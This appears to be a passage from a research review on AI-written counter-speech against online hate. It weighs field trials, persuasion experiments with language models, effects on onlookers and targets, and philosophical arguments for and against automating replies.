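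The results also look different when conversations are counted per invitation. Multiplying the rates gives at most 2.4 reflective conversations per hundred invitations in the first wave and 3.1 in the second. Hostile conversations fell from about six per hundred invitations to about one. By this measure, the new approach reduced hostile conversations much more than it increased reflective ones.

Foote and colleagues compared each user's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. No bot significantly changed how toxic people's comments were, how often they commented, or whether moderators removed another of their comments. The effects were still not significant when all the bots were pooled. Participants who had reflected on their behaviour did not improve more than those who hadn't.

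The trial divided 553 conversations among five bots, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result casts some doubt on the large declines in the Samurai Labs trial, which had no random assignment.

Some people who expressed regret but carried on as before may have said what they thought the bot or the researchers wanted to hear. Others may have had little to improve. Users with more toxic histories were much more likely to have hostile conversations, so the reflective participants may mostly have been people who were rarely toxic. Quite a few already knew they were being toxic, including one who enjoyed venting from behind a keyboard without "real" repercussions. Explaining to such a person that insults are hurtful is unlikely to achieve much.

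### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known result in favour of AI persuasion. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

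According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal later issued an expression of concern about the paper after the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explained that the paper and the analysis had applied different screening criteria, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data record, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), appeared in September 2026. It lists 2,044 believers for the main analyses, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract, and both headline findings stand.

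In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran new experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which mattered. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment, GPT-4** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
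| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment, GPT-5.2** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so rapport or apparent neutrality may still contribute to a smaller extent. Most participants remained believers. After the standard conversation with GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory now leaned against it.

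In 91% of the conversations where GPT-4 argued without facts, its first message asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. This is close to the empathy strategy that counter-speakers use, and it came with the smallest change in belief.

Some conspiracy theories, unlike those about vaccines or the moon landing, are close to hate speech. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the approach to beliefs that have fed hostility to Jews for centuries. Their result is the best reason to think that an AI could weaken some of the beliefs behind hateful posts, at least among people who finish the conversation.

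### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated a UK policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about a neutral topic. The debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers moved it by 6.9 points.

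The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true.

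A separate experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants received another £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave this time.

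### Length and content

The field trials and the paid studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Participants | Treatment | Outcome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bär and colleagues | Authors of hateful posts, not asked beforehand | One public reply | Posts over two weeks | Llama 3 70B |
| Foote and colleagues | Unpaid users who accepted an invitation | Private conversation | Comments over four weeks | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
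| Costello and colleagues (2026) | Paid believers in a conspiracy theory | Conversation or one message | Belief straight afterwards | GPT-4, GPT-5.2 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Paid participants | Conversation, median of six turns | Opinion or donation straight afterwards | Six models, from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 |

Several of these studies varied one feature at a time, and their results make some explanations less likely, though no single comparison between the studies can isolate a cause.

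The number of turns probably matters little. In the conspiracy experiments, one tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. On Reddit, full conversations had no detectable effect on behaviour.

Length could matter more. The AI that beat the debaters wrote roughly 1,800 words over six replies, and a 40-word reply can't hold that much evidence. But the same AI moved opinion by nearly ten points when its replies averaged 55 words, for a total of only about 350 words over six or so replies.

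The content of the replies seems a more likely cause. The prompts used on X told the model to explain the harm and to show empathy or warn of consequences, but did not ask for evidence against claims in the post. These replies were much like the no-evidence version of the conspiracy conversation, though the comparison is imperfect because hateful posts often contain no claim to refute.

Participants in the conspiracy experiments had just written down what they believed and why, so the AI could address their actual reasons. An AI replying on social media would have to guess those reasons from a post, even when the post makes a factual claim.

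### Paid participants and strangers

Paid participants have to read what the AI writes, or at least click through it, whereas users on X can ignore the notification. If only a quarter of users read a reply, and it cut hateful posts by a fifth among those who did, the average would fall by 5%, or about 0.45 posts per user. That is less than half the one reduction that reached significance on X, so a trial of the same size would probably not detect it. A real benefit could therefore go undetected because many users don't read the replies, but this can't explain why some measures got worse.

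Resistance to persuasion is a less convincing explanation. Costello and colleagues recruited people without mentioning conspiracy theories, so participants had not volunteered to have their beliefs challenged. Telling them that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the conversation's effect. Across three experiments, belief among people with low trust in AI still fell by about 10.7 points more than in a control group. Social pressure also did little to protect the beliefs. Among participants whose friends and family were most likely to share the theory, the conversation reduced belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group.

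All these people had nonetheless agreed to take part in research, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who wouldn't opt into such conversations may respond differently. The Reddit participants had also opted in without pay, so willingness to talk is evidently not enough to change how someone behaves.

Refusals also limit what a successful chatbot could achieve. If 12% of invited users accept, a chatbot that halved the toxicity of everyone who accepted would reduce the total toxicity of invited users by about 6%, assuming those who accepted were as toxic as the rest. The true figure would probably be lower, since the users with the worst histories tended to have the most hostile conversations.

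### Beliefs and habits

Most of the strong results come from asking people what they believed a few minutes after the conversation, while the field trials counted what people did over the following weeks. Fading effects can't explain much of the difference in results, because the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted two months and the field trials covered at most one.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured opinions and behaviour in the same experiments and found that AI can change both. They recruited nearly 15,000 UK adults and had AI models encourage them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate site and enter their name and email address. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one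 experiment and 19.7 in the other.

However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. With so few conditions, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The results for particular strategies are more informative. Prompting the AI to fill the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. So adding evidence to counter-speech might change more minds without reducing how much hate people post.

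In the petition experiments, opinions moved most among people who had not supported the petition, but signing increased most among those who already supported it. The conversations seem to have worked partly by getting sympathetic people to act. This may be another difficulty for counter-speech, because someone who has just posted hate is seldom sympathetic to a request for civility.

Signing a petition or giving away a few pence also takes only one decision, made while the conversation is fresh, whereas a user who wants to stop insulting people has to hold back repeatedly, usually when angry and in places where others are trading insults. Several of the Reddit participants already disapproved of their own behaviour and said they slipped easily when provoked. Help at the moment of posting may be more useful to them than a better argument.

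In these two trials, as in the earlier ones, the researchers did not survey users about their beliefs, so some replies may have changed minds without affecting the outcomes the researchers counted.

### Older and newer models

Both field trials used models far behind those available at the end of 2026, and newer ones may well argue better. In the conspiracy experiments, the standard conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points with GPT-5.2 and 10.9 with GPT-4, though the two experiments also used different samples and slightly different procedures.

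Model age can't be the main reason for the gap, because GPT-4 produced large changes in belief in paid studies during the same period in which the Reddit bots, some of them also running on GPT-4, had no detectable effect on behaviour. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality between its replies and those of Llama 3. On X, a handful of fixed warnings written by people did at least as well as anything the model wrote, which suggests that the model's replies did not fail for lack of eloquence.

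A better model would probably help most in long conversations with willing people, where it has room to draw on more information. It has less room in a 40-word reply, which the recipient may never open. Repeating the X trial with a current model would show whether the newer replies work better, but not why. Researchers could learn more by also assigning authorship (human or machine) independently of whether the reply is tailored, and by comparing replies with and without evidence.

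## Effects on onlookers and on the people attacked

A reply that fails to persuade the person it answers can still do some good, because other people read it. The person who called refugees parasites in the town's Facebook group may never look at the reply, but a neighbour who half believed the claim about the flats might see the council's figures and stop believing it. Another might notice that people in this group object to such language and decide not to like the post. Someone who disliked the post but had kept quiet might add a comment. A refugee from Mill Lane who read the thread would find at least one reply on her side.

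Onlookers also tend to outnumber the people arguing. If 500 people read a thread, a reply that persuades one in a hundred of them changes five minds, more than a reply that is certain to persuade the person it answers but no one else.

Replying to an abusive post could also make things worse. Platforms often promote posts that attract comments, so the reply may bring the post more readers. The person who posted it may answer with something nastier. Onlookers who might have objected may decide that a person or bot has already dealt with it.

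### Likes, deletions and hostile answers

Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, measured how onlookers reacted on Twitter. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they searched for xenophobic tweets by users who were probably in the United States and checked each tweet by hand. The analysis covers 2,102 tweets, each from a different user. They randomly assigned each user to receive either no reply or one of four kinds of message from accounts run by people for the trial.

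Three of the four kinds of message asked the user to take the perspective of the group under attack. One told users to imagine reading the tweet as a member of that group. Another asked them to "think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" and compare the two experiences. The third described a friend or colleague from the group who was hurt by such tweets. The fourth kind only expressed disapproval of the language.

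| Outcome after four weeks | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective messages | P-value, perspective against no reply | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Likes per tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Retweets per tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.178 | 0.356 |

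The perspective messages clearly increased deletions. They probably reduced likes, although that result is not significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no significant fall afterwards in the number of xenophobic tweets or their share of all tweets. Disapproval had no significant effect on any of the outcomes measured. The comparison with the user's own experience did slightly better than the other two perspective messages, but chance could explain the differences.

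At these rates, 1,000 perspective messages would cause 36 extra deletions and 1,060 fewer likes. The two figures overlap because the team counted a deleted tweet as having no likes. Tweets in the control group that stayed up averaged 2.08 likes. If the 36 extra deleted tweets would have averaged about the same, deleting them accounts for about 75 of the lost likes, or 7%. The true share could be higher, since users may be more likely to delete tweets that are attracting attention. But deletion could explain the whole drop only if those 36 tweets would otherwise have averaged about 30 likes, some fourteen times the control group's average.

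If the drop is real, most of it therefore seems to come from onlookers. Likes are very unevenly spread, which makes the average unstable. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about eight likes, four times the control group's average. If two tweets with 100 likes each landed in the control group by chance, they would raise its average by 0.3, nearly a third of the gap. Gennaro and colleagues got similar results when they transformed the counts to limit the influence of such outliers, so outliers are less likely to explain the drop than the raw averages suggest.

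Even if the drop is real, its cause is unclear. The messages may have made people who saw the tweet less willing to like it, or fewer people may have seen it. Twitter began showing view counts only in December 2022, too late for this trial.

The 1,470 replies of all four kinds also drew 418 answers from the users they were aimed at. Of these, 13 were apologies, 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied, and 225 were neutral. At that rate, 1,000 replies would produce about nine apologies and 120 hostile answers, which onlookers and the people attacked can also read. A full account of the benefits would have to weigh the hostile answers against the 36 deleted tweets. This would require knowing how many insulted the minority again and how many insulted only the account, but the published categories do not separate the two.

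### A field experiment with AI-written replies

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that had view counts and used replies written by a model. In August and September 2023, the team's system searched for Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. GPT-4 drafted replies of at most 200 characters, drawing on 23 articles the team had vetted, at about five US cents per reply. Human reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 drafts, 238 of them because the original tweet was not hateful. The team posted 753 replies from an account that identified itself as a bot, and left 729 hateful tweets unanswered as a control group.

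Their main measure was the number of likes a tweet gained for each view it gained. They reported the results separately for original tweets and for tweets that were themselves replies, and for two minimum numbers of new views:

| Hateful tweet | Likes per 1,000 views, unanswered | Likes per 1,000 views, answered | P-value for likes | Replies from other users per 1,000 views, unanswered and answered |
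|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 views | 34.6 | 26.6 | 0.027 | 3.2 and 8.1 |
| Original, at least 100 views | 36.5 | 33.7 | 0.279 | 2.6 and 3.4 |
| Reply, at least 10 views | 33.1 | 36.2 | 0.775 | 2.8 and 13.4 |
| Reply, at least 100 views | 37.9 | 31.9 | 0.148 | 2.2 and 3.0 |

The main result is the 23% fall in likes per view in the first row, the only one of the four differences in likes that is significant. The tests appear to be one-sided, checking only whether the bot reduced likes. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, to just above 0.05. The filtering was also uneven, because reviewers dropped 168 drafts for reasons other than a misclassified tweet, such as poor quality or invented facts. Unanswered tweets had no drafts to reject, so the control group may have kept the kind of awkward tweets that were removed from the other group.

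In the trial, the bot's replies do not seem to have brought the hate a bigger audience. In the first row, the median tweet gained 78 views if the bot answered it and 87.5 if it did not. But at 78 views, eight fewer likes per 1,000 views is less than one like per tweet. Among original tweets with at least 100 views, likes per view fell by only 8%, and Podolak and colleagues suggest that other replies drowned out the bot's. If so, this is a problem for an operator who writes for onlookers, because replies are easiest to notice on tweets that few people see.

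The last column gives more reason for concern. Among tweets with at least 10 views, replies per view, not counting the bot's own, rose by 158% for original tweets and 387% for tweets within a thread. These percentages exaggerate the change somewhat, since a single reply to a tweet with 20 views counts as 50 replies per 1,000 views. The rise was smaller and less certain among tweets with at least 100 views. Podolak and colleagues did not sort the replies into support, objections and abuse. They suspect that many came from the tweet's author or from people already following the discussion, in which case the bot was mostly starting arguments.

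About half of the bot's replies linked to a source. Original tweets that received a bot reply with a link had a 24% larger increase in replies than those that received one without, and no greater reduction in likes. The team did not assign the links at random, so the bot may have used them more on subjects people like to argue about.

### What onlookers believe

Someone can withhold a like and still believe the post. Most researchers who have asked onlookers what they believe studied false claims about health and science. In their book *Observed correction*, Bode and Vraga (2025) use that term for public corrections of misinformation that other people witness. According to the Social Science Research Council, their case rests on eleven experiments, seven surveys and dozens of interviews.

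*Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* (Vraga and Bode, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,543 participants on claims about hot baths. Some participants saw a World Health Organization graphic correcting the claims, posted by either the organisation or an ordinary user. The graphic reduced the belief that a hot bath raises body temperature, by about the same amount whoever posted it. It had no detectable effect on the belief that a hot bath prevents COVID-19, which is the more important belief for anyone deciding how to protect themselves.

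That ordinary users succeed equally well is encouraging for counter-speakers without an official title. According to *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, survey experiments generally show that corrections make beliefs more accurate and almost never strengthen belief in the false claim. Evidence from real platforms is much scarcer. The same article cites an observational study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of corrections, though onlookers may have read some of them without responding.

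Onlookers can also be too ready to believe a correction. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports experiments with 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany, who judged true and false news posts on subjects such as health and climate change. Corrective replies made people less likely to believe or engage with false posts. Replies that wrongly called true posts false had the same effects on those posts. The researchers found no evidence that people who scored higher on reflective thinking were less affected.

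This makes a counter-speech agent's mistakes more serious. A mistaken reply wrongs the author and also misleads every onlooker who trusts it. In the worked example of detection above, more than half of the flags were wrong. An agent whose factual claims were wrong that often could do onlookers more harm than good, even if its replies were well written.

In *Correcting What's True*, Vraga and Bode (2025) advise against sharing a false story to debunk it, because audiences take sharing as a sign of endorsement. An agent would therefore do better to reply beneath a false post than to repost it with a comment. Reposting would also spread the post to new readers.

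### Whether onlookers join in

Organised groups of human counter-speakers seem to draw other people into a discussion. Sonntag (2019), in *Social Norms and Xenophobia*, studied #ichbinhier, the German counterpart of #jagärhär. The #ichbinhier group then had about 35,000 members. Each day it chose one or two news articles on Facebook that were attracting a lot of hate, and its members commented on them. Sonntag used records from the organisers' chat to compare the chosen articles with similar ones that had narrowly missed selection.

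The chosen articles received up to 50% more comments and likes on comments. Part of the increase came from people outside the group. Up to 20% more new users who had not taken part in any of the group's actions joined these discussions, and they tended to be more moderate than the people commenting on the other articles. The number of hateful comments stayed about the same, so a reader would see about as many as before, but with more disagreement around them. Because total comments rose, the hateful share among people outside the group fell by about three percentage points.

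The Dangerous Speech Project's *Counterspeech annotated bib 2024* describes how the group #jagärhär planned its work to take advantage of Facebook's algorithms. Members also said that belonging to the group emboldened them to speak up more often, but a lone bot gives onlookers no group to belong to.

A single reply may not be enough to prompt onlookers to act. In *Tackling Hate Speech Online* (Jia and Schumann, 2025), 250 UK adults read a thread containing a racist insult against Chinese people. Some saw no reply to the insult, while the others saw one that tried to educate the racist, called on others to step in, changed the subject or insulted the racist back. Participants then rated how likely they were to react in each of eight ways, such as reporting the insult, comforting the victim or sharing the post.

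Overall, the replies made no difference to these intentions. In the only planned comparison with a significant result, a change of subject made people more inclined to ignore the thread (4.16 on a five-point scale, against 3.62 with no reply). With about 50 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, the effect of perspective messages on deletions was 0.14 standard deviations. This experiment would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size on onlookers.

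The averages hint that onlookers leave counter-speech to whoever has already spoken. After the educational reply, the kind most agents would write, onlookers' average inclination to ignore the thread was 4.10, nearly as high as after the change of subject. Jia and Schumann had not planned to test this comparison, and the result may be due to chance.

Cypris (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate*, found a more hopeful result with repeated exposure. Participants visited a mock forum several times over two weeks and saw hateful comments followed either by counter-speech or only by neutral replies. From this and other experiments, Cypris concludes that counter-speech emboldens onlookers to object to hate themselves. It also affected how serious they thought the hate was and what they thought other people approved of. An agent could provide repeated exposure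 more easily than volunteers can. However, the replies in Cypris's forum appeared to come from other users, and onlookers may learn less from a machine's replies about what their community accepts.

Wang and colleagues tested a bot called Civilbot with 52 Chinese adults aged 18 to 27 who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. On a simulated discussion site, each participant read eight hateful posts, each followed by a GPT-5 reply posted under a name that identified it as the platform's own bot. They rated the replies 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of their reasons. Participants' confidence in answering hate and their willingness to take part rose only slightly. The study had no control group, so some of that rise may have come from answering the same questions twice.

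The interviews are more informative because they show that the same bot can push people in opposite directions. Some participants picked up arguments from Civilbot that they could use themselves. Others were relieved that they no longer had to speak, and said they would just "like" its reply. One participant was discouraged when Civilbot argued badly, reasoning that the AI knew the topic better and had still failed. Another wanted to correct a reply because it was so far off the point. A flawed bot might therefore prompt some people to speak up who would have stayed silent if it had argued well, though an operator could hardly rely on this.

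Participants preferred reasoning to emotional appeals, especially when the tone was friendly. Several found it hollow when a machine declared solidarity. They also wanted Civilbot to be politer than they were, and some were uneasy about a machine attacking a human. When a post was only mildly hostile, a rebuke could seem excessive and make the bot look like the aggressor.

Some participants advised using the bot only on hateful posts that attract a lot of attention. That makes sense if the aim is to reach onlookers, but in the Polish trial the bot had no clear effect on likes among the more widely seen tweets. Answering before a post has spread might work better, but the agent would have to predict which posts will spread.

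### The people attacked

Counter-speakers often say they want to support the targets, but researchers have seldom asked targets whether counter-speech helps. None of the field experiments described so far included a survey of targets. Cypris cites earlier research in which seeing others speak up gave targets support and reassurance, but gives the subject only a short paragraph.

The most direct experiment is *I'll be there for you* (Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem, 2021), which analysed data from 328 Muslims living in Germany. They saw an invented Facebook post about daycare centres that had stopped serving pork. The control group saw a neutral comment beneath it. The rest saw a comment that called Muslims parasites, either alone or followed by a reply that defended Muslims. The reply came from "Mark", who said he was not a Muslim, or "Malik", who said he was.

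The hateful comment made participants feel more threatened as Muslims, and neither reply reduced that feeling. The estimated threat was slightly higher with a reply than without one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Obermaier and colleagues suggest that one supportive comment may not be enough, which would be a reason to prefer a group like #ichbinhier over a single bot.

The replies had one effect, which was that participants who saw either of them were less inclined to write something insulting about non-Muslim Germans, by almost 0.6 points on a five-point scale. That could prevent escalation. However, the p-value was 0.04 for each reply, and the effect did not come about as the team had predicted, through changes in how threatened and responsible people felt. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

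Obermaier and colleagues did not measure whether the replies comforted participants or made them more willing to stay on the site. Both replies appeared to come from people, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on how targets respond to a counter-speech bot. Several onlookers interviewed about Civilbot found its declarations of solidarity empty, and targets may feel the same. Targets who mistook the bot for a neighbour might feel better, but partly because they overestimated how many neighbours were on their side.

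Targets benefit more clearly when a hateful post is deleted before they see it, but they may also be harmed most when a reply provokes another insult. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, hostile answers were more than three times as common as extra deletions. Until researchers ask targets whether the chance of a deletion is worth the risk of another insult, operators who claim to act on their behalf can only guess what they would choose.

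### Writing for the author or for the audience

The reply most likely to reach an interlocutor may be a poor one for everybody else. For the post about Mill Lane, an agent might choose between these (again with invented facts):

- For the author: "Ten years is a rotten wait. Has anyone told you why it's taken so long? The advice centre on Bridge Street can ask the council to review your application."
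- For onlookers: "Refugee families got 4 of last year's 212 council flats, from the same waiting list as everyone else. The figures are on the council's website. And nobody on Mill Lane is a parasite."
- For the families: "The Mill Lane Residents' Association is glad to have you as neighbours."

The first reply takes the author's grievance seriously and offers help with it, but onlookers would see somebody answer a slur with sympathy and leave a false claim uncorrected. A refugee might take it for agreement. The second responds to the claim and the slur, but it also embarrasses the author in front of the whole town, and people in that position often stick to their views more stubbornly. The third is addressed to the families and does almost nothing to change the author's mind. It would probably mean more if a real residents' association posted it from an account it openly ran than if it came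 from a bot claiming to be glad.

One participant in the Civilbot study saw the same problem, warning that the closer a reply gets to the hater's motive, "the farther you may be from the other readers". Wang and colleagues answer that a bot should study the motive to argue better in front of onlookers, not to appease the person who posted. Their answer makes onlookers the bot's intended audience, but the conflict remains because people rarely want to hear an argument that exposes their motives in public.

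A single reply can work on both the author and onlookers. The perspective messages were addressed to the author, and they increased deletions while probably reducing likes from onlookers. Where an operator must choose, the size of the audience should count for a lot. Suppose a sympathetic reply has a 5% chance of changing the author's mind and no effect on onlookers, while a factual one has no effect on the author and changes the mind of one onlooker in a thousand. The factual reply does better once more than 50 people read it. If changing the author's mind is worth ten times as much as changing an onlooker's, because the author would otherwise keep posting, the threshold rises to 500. More than half of the original tweets in the first row of the Polish trial gained fewer than 100 views, so on those assumptions an agent should often write for the author.

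An operator could also correct the claim in public and invite the person who made it to talk in private, though few people accepted such an invitation in the Reddit trial by Foote and colleagues.

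## The argument for automation and its objections

The experiments suggest that replies sometimes do a little good and occasionally some harm. They can't settle whether anyone should hand the job to machines, because that also depends on what else people could do about the posts and on what happens when many operators run agents at once. The case for automation usually runs like this:

1. Hateful and false posts do harm when nobody answers them.
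2. Answering them is better than removing them.
3. People answer too rarely, and those who do pay for it.
4. Machines can answer well enough.
5. So machines should answer.

Even if the four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it might be better to get more people to answer. Some of the premises are also much stronger than others.

### Harm and repetition

Few people dispute that the posts do harm. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, an expert report by Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026), cites research linking exposure to online hate with lower wellbeing, less trust in other people and withdrawal from debate. In *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?*, Lepoutre (2019) describes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that people can take part in public life without fear only if they can see that others accept them as equals. This view helps explain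 why silence might make the harm worse. When a town's Facebook group is discussing whether refugees are parasites, the refugees who live there lose the assurance that they are accepted, and if nobody objects they have no reason to regain it.

A reply may not undo the harm done by the speech it answers. The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan compares answering oppressive speech to trying to "unring a bell", because it is easier to bring an idea into a conversation than to get it out. Someone who protests that refugees are not parasites keeps the conversation on whether they are. Repeating a political falsehood to rebut it may also make it more familiar, and people more readily believe familiar claims. Lepoutre cites a leaflet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that set myths about vaccines beside the facts. People who had read it were more likely to mistake the myths for facts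 than people who hadn't.

Lepoutre thinks this counts only against negative counter-speech, which repeats a claim in order to deny it. Positive counter-speech asserts something true that is incompatible with the claim, without mentioning the claim. Before the Brexit referendum, opponents who disputed that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week kept drawing attention to the figure. Lepoutre suggests they could instead have given the real payment as a share of public spending. Some evidence supports this approach. People are more likely to give up a false report of how a fire started if they hear what did start it. By this standard, the reply that ended "nobody on Mill Lane is a parasite" should have stopped after the sentence about the waiting list.

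Such backfiring is rare, as the experiments on corrections suggested. In their survey *Counterspeech*, Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) caution that the evidence for this comes only from experiments on fact-checking. Those experiments measure belief, so they can't show whether repeated denials keep a group's standing open to debate. Lepoutre argues that governments are especially prone to this problem because people pay so much attention to what they say. An automated agent could run into it through volume. If it denied that refugees are parasites under ten thousand posts, it might well use the phrase more than anyone else on the site.

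### Answering or removing

The usual argument for replying to hateful posts rather than removing them is that replies silence nobody. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, Lepoutre argues that counter-speech also blocks the harm hate does to people's dignity better than a ban does. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues point out that much hostile material is "awful but lawful", so platforms decide for themselves whether to remove it, and large American ones have been cutting back on professional moderation. In practice, the choice for many of the posts an agent would find is therefore between a reply and no response.

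One objection to automated counter-speech is that a reply leaves the original post up. *More Speech To Remedy Harmful Speech*, published in The Spoke, gives the example of a white man who yells racist epithets at a woman of colour on her way to work. No reply can undo the fact that she heard them. Nobody can do much about that on a street, but a platform can delete a post before more of the people it attacks see it.

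Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson argue that restrictions are hard to justify if replies reduce harm just as well, but that there is a case for well-targeted restrictions if replies generally fail. The field experiments found small and uncertain effects, so the general claim that replying to posts works better than removing them looks doubtful. Someone arguing for automation can still make the weaker claim that replying is better than doing nothing when a post is going to stay up anyway.

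### Who answers now

Most people who see hate speech online don't intervene. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues cite a study in which only a quarter of Germans who had seen it had ever done so. *Designing Psychologically Grounded Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Bystander-Based Cyberaggression Intervention* (Park, 2026) cites an analysis of more than two million posts, which found that bystanders intervened in one in six Twitter threads and under 40% of Reddit discussions.

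Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024), in *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all in the United States, and interviewed ten people who had systematically answered hate for two to ten years. In the survey, 22% said they came across hate frequently or all the time, but only 8% responded to it that often. One interviewee spent up to two hours at a time looking for posts worth answering. Another had learned to write less: "The less I say, the less room I give people to attack." Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson add that targets who answer hate suffer twice, since they have to attend closely to the abuse and then work to limit its effect on others.

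This is the best part of the case for automation. Nobody can wear an agent down with insults, and it doesn't lose an evening to an argument. But the survey also asked people why they had kept quiet, and they could choose several reasons:

| Reason for not responding | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Didn't think it would have an impact | 73% |
| Didn't want anger, hate or threats in return | 31% |
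| Didn't know what to say | 22% |
| Didn't have time | 21% |
| Didn't know how to say it | 17% |

An agent addresses the four least common reasons people gave for not replying. By far the most common reason was doubt that a reply would do anything, and automation doesn't remove that doubt. If these people are right, an agent would just produce useless replies quickly. If they are wrong, showing them that replies work might bring more people into the discussion, which would weaken the case for using a machine.

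### Three things a reply can do

Machine-written replies are often good enough as text, which is why the experts in the study by Martone and colleagues left many drafts untouched. In a later stage, 37 people judged the expert-revised replies from a bystander's point of view. Replies that followed fact-checkers' rules were good at correcting the facts but poor at encouraging empathy with the group under attack, and the reverse was true of replies that followed NGOs' rules. Replies that followed a mixture of the two sets of rules did about as well on each measure as the better of the other two types.

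The judges were rating words, though, and people also do things with words, such as promising, warning and objecting. Whether they succeed depends on more than the wording. A wedding guest who says "I now pronounce you husband and wife" has married nobody. In the same way, a machine might write a faultless objection that fails to do what a person's objection would have done. The Mill Lane post said that refugees get new flats "while locals wait ten years", and a reply to it might do any of these (invented, as before):

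- Refute a claim: "Refugee families got 4 of last year's 212 flats."
- Refuse a presumption: "What do you mean, locals? They live here."
- Stand with the people attacked: "I'm at number 12, and I'm glad you moved in."

Refuting a claim is the part of counter-speech that least needs a person. The council's figures are as useful from a machine as from a councillor, as long as they are right and readers can check them. Readers also have to trust the source. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson note that fact-checkers rarely dispel false beliefs among people who distrust them, but human fact-checkers already have that problem. In the survey by Mun and colleagues, 66% liked the idea of a bot that posts relevant facts, a higher share than for any other kind of bot.

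Refusing a presumption is more complicated. People often convey prejudice by taking it for granted, as in "even a woman could do that", an example from Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson. Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, liken this to a toxin that builds up in the body unnoticed. If hearers let the remark pass, they have in effect accepted what it presupposes. The philosopher Rae Langton's remedy is "blocking", in which a hearer states the presupposition openly and declines to go along with it. According to the abstract of her lecture in Stockholm University's *Wedberg Lectures 2022* (2022), blocking can retroactively undo harmful speech without refuting it, because hearers supply some of the conditions the speech needs to work. One such condition can be the speaker's authority. The author of the Mill Lane post, for instance, writes as a spokesman for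 the locals.

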